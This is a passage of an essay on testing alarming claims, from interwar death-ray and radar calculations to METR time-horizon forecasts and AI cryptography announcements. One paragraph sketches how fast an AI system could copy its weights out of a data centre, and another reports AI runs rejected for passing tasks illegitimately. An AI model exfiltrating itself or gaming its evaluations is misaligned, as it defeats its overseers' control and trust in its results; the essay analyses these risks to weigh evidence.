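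The strength of a radio wave is measured in volts per metre. At distance r, a half-wave antenna carrying one ampere produces a field of 60/r. An antenna 18 metres above the ground also gets a reflection from the ground that doubles the field in the bomber's direction:

E = 2 × 60 / 8,500 ≈ 14.1 millivolts per metre

The wing then acts as a receiving antenna. Its current depends on the field, the wavelength (50 m), how strongly a half-wave antenna favours its best direction (1.64) and its resistance (73 ohms):

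I = 0.0141 × 50 × √(1.64 / (480π² × 73)) ≈ 1.54 milliamperes

That current radiates, and some of the wave returns to the ground:

E(returned) = 0.00154 × √(60 × 1.64 × 73) / 8,500 ≈ 15 microvolts per metre

Watson-Watt gave about 20 microvolts because he was calculating the field directly under the aircraft, where the distance is shorter. Short-wave broadcasting stations commonly used about 15 amperes, and 15 × 15 microvolts is a little over 0.2 millivolts per metre. After a generous allowance for losses, he estimated about a tenth of a millivolt, which ordinary receivers of the time could pick up.

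The two calculations come out so differently because a weapon has to deliver energy to its target, while a detector needs only a measurable signal. With 15 amperes in the antenna, the wave reaching the bomber would carry about a tenth of a milliwatt per square metre. The death ray needed about nine million times as much, and nothing in the cockpit would amplify the heat. The returning wave would be nearly a million times weaker than the one reaching the bomber, but a receiver could amplify it using its own power supply.

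### Being wrong by a factor of ten

The radar calculation was so simple, and its result so important, that Watson-Watt didn't quite trust it. He admitted he was nervous that he and Wilkins had "got a factor of ten wrong", but said that "even that would not be fatal".

This remark is about the margin for error, which is how wrong a calculation can be before its conclusion changes. The returned field weakens with the square of the distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. If the true field were ten times weaker than calculated, an aircraft would have to be about 2.7 kilometres away, instead of 8.5, to return the same signal. That range would be disappointing, but engineers could recover the lost distance with a stronger transmitter or a better receiver.

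The death ray calculation had an even larger margin for error than the radar one, but it showed that the device was not feasible. The ray would have needed thirty megawatts, 3,000 times what Daventry radiated, and even a tenth of that would have been far out of reach. Neither conclusion depended on exact numbers. The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did a similarly short calculation about a uranium bomb in 1940, and readers should again ask how wrong the numbers could be without changing the conclusion.

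The margin did not cover the full range that Watson-Watt proposed. His February 1935 memorandum suggested locating aircraft up to 100 miles (160 kilometres) away. By the same formula, the signal from that distance would be at least 350 times weaker than from 8.5 kilometres, and well under a microvolt per metre. In terms of the five-part list, the calculation strongly supported possibility, but much of the performance still had to be engineered. The Air Ministry sensibly wanted a demonstration before going further, and got one near Daventry on 26 February.

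Radar didn't need to be perfect to be worth building, because the alternative was to listen for aircraft. The ministry had been planning a line of concrete sound reflectors, up to 60 metres across, to protect the approaches to London. According to Radar Pages, the largest could detect an aircraft 30 to 40 kilometres away, which gave about four minutes' warning if it was flying at 500 km/h. By the time the sound arrived, the aircraft had moved about 15 kilometres. A radar with a range of 160 kilometres would give 19 minutes' warning, and its waves would make the round trip in about a thousandth of a second.

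### Ruling out one design or every design

A believer in death rays could fairly have objected that Watson-Watt had ruled out only one kind. Watson-Watt considered radio waves that would heat the pilot, sent from antennas that engineers could build in 1935. An inventor might have had in mind a different wave, or a way of stopping the engine instead.

The objection is stronger than it first looks, because the energy needed to warm a pilot doesn't rule out death rays in general. Only about one kilowatt has to reach him, roughly what an electric heater uses. The transmitter needs gigawatts because nearly all the power misses him, and a perfectly aimed beam would avoid that waste. The difficulty is aiming it. An antenna must be roughly 600 wavelengths across to put most of its beam on a target one metre wide at 600 metres. That is 60 metres for waves 10 centimetres long, but less than a millimetre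 for visible light. Physicists built the first laser in 1960, and the United States Navy has since shot down small drones with a laser.

Watson-Watt was still right about the claim he had to judge. A ministry deciding what to fund in 1935 needed to know what could work in the next few years, and nobody then had a powerful source of narrow beams. His calculation would have been misleading only as an argument that no beam weapon would ever work. A negative result should therefore come with a list of its assumptions, so that later readers can see when one is no longer true.

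An inventor who says his device uses an unknown wave can't cite what physicists know about radio as support. He has to supply his own evidence, which Grindell Matthews never did.

### What there is to calculate about AI

A few claims about AI allow a calculation like Watson-Watt's. Suppose someone warns that a system could copy itself out of a company's data centre, and that its parameters fill one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the copy would take a little over two hours, so the connection speed doesn't rule out such an escape. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the copy would take about three months, and somebody would have time to notice. These figures are illustrations, and a company could replace them with its own.

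No such limit applies to most warnings about AI. A short program can shut down a hospital's computers using the hospital's own electricity, so the attacker needs to deliver very little energy. In this respect an AI system is more like the radar receiver than the death ray. There is also no accepted theory for predicting a model's dangerous capabilities from its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

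The nearest equivalent for AI is to measure what systems can do now, see how quickly that has been changing, and extend the trend. This inference is weaker than Watson-Watt's, because he relied on laws of radio that engineers used every day, whereas a trend in past results may not continue.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. When the system succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person. The time horizon does not measure how long the system can run unattended.

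METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the version that METR (2026) set out in March, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which is chosen here for illustration, a system would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting about 1.2 hours and on a third of those lasting 40. The horizon shrinks by a factor of ten when the required success rate goes from 50% to 80%, so a claim that quotes a horizon without its success rate leaves out something important.

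The horizon has grown very fast. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026, also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

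### One extrapolation

Suppose someone claims that AI systems will soon succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If the working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, two more doublings are needed:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon) = 3.6 × log₂(160/40) = 7.2 months

That gives late June 2027, but both inputs are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that an error as large as the usual difference between people's working speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For the doubling time, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an earlier METR estimate of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which includes the newest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days). The fast and slow cases below combine the extremes of both inputs.

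| Case | Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 92 hours | 3.4 months | 3 months | February 2027 |
| Central | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months | June 2027 |
| Slow | 17 hours | 5.2 months | 17 months | April 2028 |

METR's original paper expected month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031, so the newer measurements point to the early end of that range.

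Watson-Watt's question about a factor of ten is easy to answer here. If GPT-6 Astra's real time horizon were 4 hours instead of 40, it would be 3.3 doublings further behind, which at 3.6 months per doubling would delay the result by about a year. An error of that size would matter little to a warning about the next five years, but it would invalidate a forecast for next summer.

An error in the doubling time is worse because it compounds. ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, which is reassuring about the past, but the trend can change speed. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability started improving faster around 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that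 METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The trend could also slow down, which would be hard to foresee because the early part of a curve that will level off looks much like exponential growth.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40, because progress seemed to be speeding up. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. The November figure of a 40-hour working week is at the very top of her first range and less than half her second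 guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that one surprising result is a poor reason to abandon a long trend.

### How good the measurements are

Watson-Watt knew the length of a wing and the current in an antenna fairly exactly, but the length of a software task is much less certain, especially for the long tasks that now matter most. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Switching to the new collection changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems were the same.

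A few tasks can therefore change a result a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried marking Opus 4.6 as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which could only improve its record. Its horizon still fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the odd failures on easy tasks. By May, METR was warning that its task collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why it has since added longer tasks.

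On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes because the system had passed illegitimately, according to Metavert. Other errors make the horizons too low. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

Even with perfect measurements, equal steps on the chart might not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from systems passing through this range, where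 longer tasks were only slightly harder.

### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can mark. Companies can train their systems very effectively on such work, because training needs a quick way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Much other work has no such quick check. For the November update, METR added tasks that needed more judgement, including designing new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

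Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sharpest criticism of this kind. He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best systems of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

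A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If real work improved as fast as the tests, it would lag a year and a half behind them, and a warning about the 2030s would hardly change. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the lag will keep growing and the chart will be a poor guide to real work at any date. But five months is a short time, and people inside a company may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Further figures from the same companies should settle much of this disagreement.

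Neither side's figures show that anybody will be harmed. In the five-part list, the horizon is evidence about performance and date. Since METR's collection includes cybersecurity tasks, a longer horizon is some evidence for a warning about cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence about growing a dangerous microbe, which requires physical work in a laboratory, or about whether a system would act against its operators.

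The believer's objection to Watson-Watt also applies to AI. A low horizon shows what one model could do with one set of tools, and someone may get much further with the same model by arranging the work differently. Cotra notes that month-long software projects usually break down into smaller pieces, while hour-long tasks mostly don't. If some AI systems managed a project and assigned pieces to others, the team might finish a far longer project than any one of them could alone. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but that it might work surprisingly well for many kinds of software. Anyone who wants to argue that AI cannot do something dangerous should therefore be as generous as Watson-Watt was to the death ray, and assume the best available model, good tools, plenty of money and a team of copies. The warning can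 wait if the system still falls short by a factor of a thousand, but two doublings of its horizon would close a gap of a factor of four.

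## Testing the claim under the examiner's conditions

A calculation like Watson-Watt's cannot settle a claim about a kind of ray unknown to physicists, but a test can, because an engine either stops or keeps running, whatever the theory. In May 1924, eleven years before the Air Ministry had Watson-Watt's figures, its officials tried to find out whether Harry Grindell Matthews could stop an engine from a distance. He gave them a demonstration, but never a test under conditions they set.

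### Fifteen yards in a private laboratory

Matthews had been making enormous claims in the newspapers that spring. According to *Matthews Ray* (1924), a cabled report in a New Zealand newspaper, he wanted to spend £3 million on a central station and surrounding substations, which would maintain a barrage for 50 miles around London that nothing an enemy sent could survive. He thought he could clear the sky in ten minutes, and that portable sets might kill locusts in peacetime. Another report, *Wizard's Rays*, described the ray instantly killing a mouse 64 feet away. Reporters themselves saw more modest effects. The motoring magazine Autocar described him stopping an engine by no visible means at a bench in his laboratory, and the magazine accepted that he could hardly be expected to explain how.

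MPs worried that Britain would lose the invention. On 22 May 1924, one told the Commons that a French syndicate wanted the patent, and another asked the government to test the ray and perhaps buy it before a foreign power did (Hansard).

A New Zealand newspaper carried the Air Ministry's statement under the title *The "Death Ray"* (Otago Daily Times, 1924). Since February, officials had been inviting Matthews to demonstrate his device. On 26 May he lit an electric lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine from about 15 yards away, in his own laboratory and with apparatus he had supplied and arranged himself. The officials said they couldn't form a definite opinion of the device under those conditions. The lamp was an Osglim, a type of neon lamp that glows near a strong high-frequency source with no wires attached. The electrical inventor Nikola Tesla had been lighting gas-filled tubes this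 way for audiences since the 1890s. Two days after the demonstration, William Leach, the under-secretary of state for air, told the Commons that his department could readily reproduce everything Matthews had shown (Hansard, 28 May 1924).

The ministry then proposed a different test, using a small petrol engine that it would supply. If Matthews stopped the engine, he would get £1,000 at once, without having to explain what his rays were or how he made them. In return, the government wanted 14 days to consider negotiating for the invention. Matthews refused and went to Paris.

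An inventor's own engine may contain a hidden switch, or an ignition that is unusually easy to disturb. A ministry engine would have ruled out both explanations, but it would not have proved that Matthews had a weapon, since a strong electrical disturbance might disrupt an ordinary ignition at 15 yards. He had talked of disabling infantry four miles away, about 470 times as far. If his ray spread out as radio waves do, it would need about 220,000 times the power to have the same effect at that distance.

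Matthews replied that he had agreed with Air Vice-Marshal Sir Geoffrey Salmond to show a Major Wimperis what he had shown a French firm, and that Wimperis's report would decide whether negotiations followed. (This was almost certainly the Wimperis who asked Watson-Watt about death rays in 1935.) Then the ministry wanted the Admiralty and the War Office to see it too. He gave those demonstrations, and the ministry asked for another test and a fortnight's wait, during which he might lose the French offer. He insisted that he was refusing the time limit, not the test. An inventor with a working ray and a rival buyer might conceivably behave like this, but stopping one engine would have taken only an afternoon, and success would presumably have raised the French offer.

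Matthews's record didn't settle the matter either, and the engine test would have made it unnecessary to argue about his record. Leach complained that Matthews had made extravagant claims before, and an MP answered that the Admiralty had paid Matthews £25,000 for steering boats by wireless.

Leach told the Commons that he could not judge the ray without proper tests, so whether there was anything in it "remains unexplored". The refusal was still some evidence against the ray. Suppose one in five inventors with a working ray would refuse such an offer, and nine in ten inventors without one. Someone who had given the ray a 1% chance of working should then lower that to about 0.2%. Further refusals should lower it again, though by less each time if the inventor has the same excuse for all of them. Matthews later turned down $25,000 to demonstrate the ray at a radio fair in New York, saying he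 was not permitted to do so outside England.

He did make a film with Pathé, but the device in it looked nothing like the one the officials had seen. According to HistoryNet, the film claimed only that the ray "may possibly" be able to destroy a city, and no test could disprove a claim worded like that.

### A sheep at a hundred yards

Histories of radar often repeat that the British government offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards. The best source for this seems to be A. P. Rowe, the secretary of Tizard's committee, who recalled it in his 1948 book *One Story of Radar*. R. Hanbury Brown, who had worked under Watson-Watt, cites Rowe in his article on Radar Pages and attributes the offer to the Air Ministry. A memorial panel near Daventry, reproduced in *How RADAR was born* by The RAF at Omaha Beach, attributes it to Tizard's committee instead. Rowe is the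 better witness because he worked for the committee, while the panel's writer misdated Baldwin's bomber speech and wrongly called him prime minister at the time. The offer was probably real, but the evidence for it is Rowe's memory, published years after the event, and neither Hanbury Brown nor the panel gives a date or the exact terms.

The sheep test was well designed. A sheep weighs about as much as a pilot, and a ray that spreads evenly needs about 43 times less power to deliver the same heat at 100 yards than at the 600 metres Watson-Watt assumed. An inventor who couldn't kill the sheep therefore couldn't have killed a bomber's crew. An easy test like this is a quick way to reject a large claim, although passing it would only have justified a harder test. It would have been unfair to a ray that stopped engines without harming animals, but the ministry had a motorcycle engine for testing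 those.

### Ten thousand aircraft at two hundred miles

In July 1934 Tesla announced a beam that would bring down a fleet of 10,000 aircraft from 200 miles away. He was a far more distinguished engineer than Matthews, and he understood the problem with rays. He said that all the power of New York City, about two million horsepower, could not kill one person 20 miles away if turned into rays. He was right, because that power spread over a sphere with a radius of 20 miles comes to about a tenth of a watt per square metre. His own device would instead fire tiny particles in a stream thinner than a hair, from a vacuum chamber with one end open to the air.

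A narrow stream of particles would avoid the spreading that makes a ray ineffective, but Tesla's claim then depended entirely on a machine that no independent examiner ever saw working. He sought money from the banker J. P. Morgan Jr., sent a technical paper to several governments and sold plans to a Soviet trading company for $25,000. In 1937 he told reporters that he had built, demonstrated and used the weapon. He also said he had never put any of it on paper, which is hard to reconcile with the plans he had sold.

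After Tesla died in January 1943, John G. Trump, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined his papers for the American government. Trump found speculation and promotion but no workable method of doing what Tesla had described. A box that supposedly held part of the weapon contained a resistance box, an ordinary piece of laboratory equipment, about 45 years old. Examining the papers was a poor substitute for testing the weapon, since Tesla might have kept the important part in his head, as he said he did. But he had had more than eight years to demonstrate the weapon by shooting down a single aircraft, or an easier target.

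### What a real death ray did to a rabbit

During the Second World War, Japanese researchers under General Sueyoshi Kusaba spent about half a million dollars building Ku-Go, a microwave death ray meant to kill people and stop engines. By 1944 they had a tube that produced 30 kilowatts at a wavelength of 80 centimetres, with a reflector one metre across. The weapon killed a rabbit at 30 metres in ten minutes and a groundhog in twenty. It hardly affected engines unless they were fully exposed to the beam. These figures come from a summary of a declassified American report on Hackaday, a hobbyists' electronics site.

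The researchers planned to combine four tubes for up to 300 kilowatts and add a much bigger reflector, hoping for the same ten-minute kill at about a kilometre. It is easy to check roughly what that would take:

1. One kilometre is about 33 times as far as 30 metres, so the beam would have to be 33² ≈ 1,100 times as strong.
2. Ten times the power leaves a factor of about 110 for the reflector to supply.
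3. A reflector concentrates the beam in proportion to the square of its width, so it would have to be about √110 ≈ 10 metres wide.

Engineers could have built one that size, but a bomber flying at 300 km/h would have been in range for only 24 seconds. The war ended before the researchers finished the larger version.

Ku-Go is the fairest trial the radio death ray ever had, because a wartime government paid for it and badly wanted it to work. Its results also make Matthews's 1924 claim about the mouse hard to believe. At 64 feet, Ku-Go's beam would have been about 2.4 times as strong as at 30 metres, and would still have taken about four minutes to kill a rabbit. A mouse would heat up faster, but hardly in an instant. Matthews would have needed a much more powerful transmitter than Japan had twenty years later.

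### A bomber over Daventry

Tizard's committee was equally suspicious of radar. According to Radar Pages, its members promptly asked for a demonstration after reading Watson-Watt's memorandum and appointed Rowe as their only observer. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who had money for research, also wanted to see an aircraft detected because calculations alone did not impress him.

The BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry was already broadcasting at a wavelength of just under 50 metres, almost exactly the one in the calculation, so nobody had to build a transmitter. Wilkins put up two aerials in a farmer's field about ten kilometres away and connected them so that the direct signal from Daventry cancelled itself out. Waves reflected from an aircraft would arrive at a different angle, so they would not cancel and would move a line on a screen. He finished adjusting the equipment by match light,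 just before the transmitter shut down at midnight. The next morning, 26 February 1935, Flight Lieutenant R. S. Blucke flew a Heyford bomber back and forth on a set course through the beam.

On the first pass Blucke was well to the east of his course and the line did not move. On the next two passes it moved in what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating", according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). The first pass improved the experiment because the line stayed still when a bomber was in the sky but out of position, which makes it less likely that the observers were watching a receiver fault or seeing what they hoped to see. Nobody had planned this, and Austin omits it, writing that everything went exactly to plan.

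Nearly every account gives eight miles as the result, but they disagree on what that figure measures. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the receiver, *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson-Watt in 1935*, puts the bomber eight miles away when the line moved. In the IET Archives version, the observers followed it for about eight miles. Radar Pages reports signals lasting about four minutes on each of three passes, and a Heyford flying at 120 miles an hour covers eight miles in that time. So the figure may well be the length of the bomber's track rather than its distance from the van.

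In either case the result was far below the 100 miles that Watson-Watt was proposing, and the equipment could detect that something was there but not locate it. The demonstration was meant to test one step of the argument, whether a real bomber reflects enough of a radio wave for a receiver to detect. The Air Ministry's funding was in proportion to that, with Dowding providing £10,000 for more experiments, not for a chain of radar stations. Austin says Dowding released the money before the flight, while Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* says the grant depended on the flight succeeding, which fits better with his wish to see a demonstration.

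A stricter examiner could have improved the Daventry test. Watson-Watt's own assistant, Wilkins, chose the field and ran the receiver, everybody knew when to expect the bomber, and Rowe belonged to a committee that was desperate for a defence. Rowe could have given Blucke a secret timetable and put Wilkins in a closed van, where he could neither see nor hear the aircraft. Wilkins would then have had to call out whenever he thought it was overhead. The ministry could safely use the looser test because later experiments on the Suffolk coast would soon have exposed a mistake.

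### Four questions about a demonstration

The following checklist is inferred from these cases and does not come from any of the historians:

1. Did the examiner choose the target and the conditions?
2. Could the demonstration have failed, and would the people watching have noticed?
3. Can outsiders repeat it?
4. How does the result compare with the claim?

| Demonstration | Examiner's conditions | Visible failure | Repeatable | Result and claim |
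|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews's laboratory, 1924 | No | Doubtful | The effects, but not the ray | An engine at 15 yards; infantry at four miles |
| The ministry's engine, 1924 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Matthews refused |
| Tesla's beam, 1934 | No | No | No | Nothing; 10,000 aircraft at 200 miles |
| Ku-Go, 1944 | No, the builders' own | Yes | Yes, with the same equipment | A rabbit at 30 metres; one kilometre planned |
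| Daventry, 1935 | Partly | Yes, on the first pass | Yes | About eight miles; 100 miles proposed |

The Daventry test fell short, with a result less than a tenth of what was proposed. A gap like that is acceptable if somebody can explain how to close it. Watson-Watt could, because he knew how the signal weakened with distance and which parts of the equipment engineers could improve. Matthews only asserted that more power would close the gap in his own results.

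### Three claims about cryptography

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced several discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Cryptography suits this checklist because a solution is often far easier to check than to find. Claims about biological weapons are much harder to test this way, since the examiner can't safely ask for the finished product.

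One discovery concerned an old puzzle about a set of elliptic curves that the American standards agency NIST published in 2000 and that are now widely used for digital signatures. The curves came from long numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, so some people suspected it had searched for ones that gave secretly weak curves. According to the usual, more innocent story, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke about getting a raise and then forgotten the wording.

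In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda listed five seeds and offered $12,288 to anyone who could show where they came from. A wrong answer would fail to produce the seeds. Three years later, in October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that they came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to verify this and paid the prize, as he explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

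The match was almost certainly not luck. Each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even with a thousand candidates for every second, the chance of matching a particular published seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁷. Valsorda therefore didn't need to trust Anthropic or know how its AI model Claude had found the answer.

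Anthropic's claim was about the origin of the seeds. It doesn't prove that the curves are safe, though someone could easily stretch it that far. Valsorda found that the method gives about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and he can't explain why the rest are missing. A determined sceptic might add that the NSA could have tried many starting times for the generator. That would have given it far less freedom than inventing the seeds outright, but still some. Anthropic told readers to treat the discovery as a fun closing chapter, since most researchers already trusted the curves.

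On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (The Record, December 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can rerun the check, which would fail on a faulty step, so the proofs are correct no matter who or what wrote them.

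Lean cannot check whether a theorem endangers anyone's messages. That depends on whether the theorem covers the systems people use and on how much computing the attack would need, and the public needed cryptographers to judge both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although the group expects the attack to improve. Someone who had heard only that a computer had verified an attack might easily have thought that the standards were broken.

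The discovery announced on 5 December is much harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have also restricted access to the research. Outsiders therefore have no method to repeat and no result to check against the claim. If the companies' word were the only evidence, their claim would be no better supported than Matthews's claim about his ray.

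But the companies took their findings to the American government, which briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, December 2026, "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..."). Because the agency can call on expert cryptographers and had no product to sell, its confirmation makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real. The confirmation would be stronger evidence if the public knew that British cryptographers had worked through the mathematics themselves rather than relied on the American briefing. The joint statement also doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, each has in effect repeated the other's result.

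None of this shows how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but slow to arrive, but outsiders can't tell without knowing which algorithms are affected and how much an attack would cost. Investors who couldn't check the claim had to guess, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

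### Keeping a method secret

The companies have a better reason for secrecy than Matthews, who was protecting a sale. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports their statement that the weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms is therefore already exposed, and publishing the method would help attackers before most users could switch to something safer.

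Watson-Watt's team also worked in secret. At Daventry they sent their driver to a far corner of the field because he had no security clearance, and Watson-Watt's nephew had to wait by the road. Rowe, however, stood in front of the screen, because he had to report to the committee that would decide. Through him, the committee could check the claim even though British newspaper readers could not.

The Air Ministry's offer of 1924 is still a good model for testing a secret method, because Matthews could have passed without explaining his method. For a weakness in cryptography, an examiner could make up a new problem that is impractical to solve without the method, withhold the answer and see whether the company finds it. If the weakness reduces the computation an attack needs but leaves the attack impractical, the examiner could use a smaller version of the problem and compare how much computation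 the company's method and the best known method need. Such a test would keep the method secret but would probably reveal which algorithm is affected, so the examiners might have to run it in private. They could still publish their names, the question they were asked and whether the company passed.

Companies can also commit to their findings in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a document but that reveals practically nothing about its contents. If Anthropic and OpenAI published the hash of their full findings now, anyone could confirm when the findings came out that nobody had changed them, assuming the weakness they found isn't in the hash function itself. The hash would not show that the findings are right. Cryptographers can go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an examiner that someone has a solution without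 revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite in their statement, helped invent the idea in the 1980s. Preparing such a proof for a long piece of new mathematics would take a lot of work, but these companies have unusual resources for it.

The case for secrecy also gets weaker as users move to safer systems, so a claimant who withholds a method should name a date or a condition for publishing it. Otherwise the claim can remain unproven indefinitely without being judged a failure. Tesla told reporters in 1937 that he would need only a little more time before he could give his beam to the world, but he never said how much, so there was no deadline to hold him to.

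## Weighing the motives of those who warn

Nearly everyone who made claims about new weapons between the wars stood to gain from being believed. That is a reason to be wary of all their claims, but it helps identify the false ones only if the people making true claims had less to gain.

Inventors such as Grindell Matthews wanted buyers. Air forces wanted funding, and their best argument for it was that bombers could win a war by themselves. Newspapers and magazines wanted readers. The New York Times ran dozens of articles on death rays, according to the website Flying Cars and Food Pills, and Time ran three in 1924. Governments wanted to frighten their rivals and sometimes to calm their own citizens. Campaigners for disarmament and campaigners for rearmament could both use the image of a burning city to support their case.

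Each of these motives also lay behind claims that were true:

| Group | Hoped-for gain | A claim that failed | A claim that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors | Buyers and investors | Matthews's ray, 1924 | Frank Whittle's jet engine, 1930 |
| Air forces | Budgets | Bombing will force surrender within weeks | Bombers can reach distant cities |
| Newspapers | Readers | Britain has a death ray, 1937 | German aircraft have destroyed Guernica, 1937 |
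| Governments | Fear abroad or calm at home | Germany's air force equals Britain's (Hitler, 1935) | Germany has an air force again (Göring, 1935) |
| Campaigners | Disarmament or rearmament | Bombers will gas whole cities | Germany is secretly building an air force (Churchill, 1934) |

These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often people with each motive were right. But if nearly everyone who makes such a claim has something to gain, whether the claim is true or false, learning that a particular person does should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose nine in ten people with a false claim would profit from it, and eight in ten people with a true one. Someone who gave a claim a 10% chance of being true should lower that to 9% on learning of the motive. Now suppose the claimant's device passes a test that nine in ten working devices would pass, but only one in twenty sham ones.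 That result should raise the same 10% to about 67%.

### The minister's ray

On 27 July 1937, MPs criticised Sir Thomas Inskip, Britain's minister for the co-ordination of defence. Without mentioning a ray, he replied that the government's research committee had "produced some very remarkable results", which he couldn't describe. He also said he hoped for immunity from air attack sooner than the eight or nine years Churchill had suggested.

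Holman follows the story from there in Airminded's *Caligula's horse's death ray — I*. On 1 August Victor Burnett, air correspondent of the Sunday Express, paraphrased the speech and added his own understanding that the most important discovery was a death ray, and that "no aircraft or living thing could penetrate it and survive". A Jamaican newspaper, the Daily Gleaner, carried the story later that month. In 2015 the historian William Fanning attributed Burnett's words to Inskip, citing the Gleaner.

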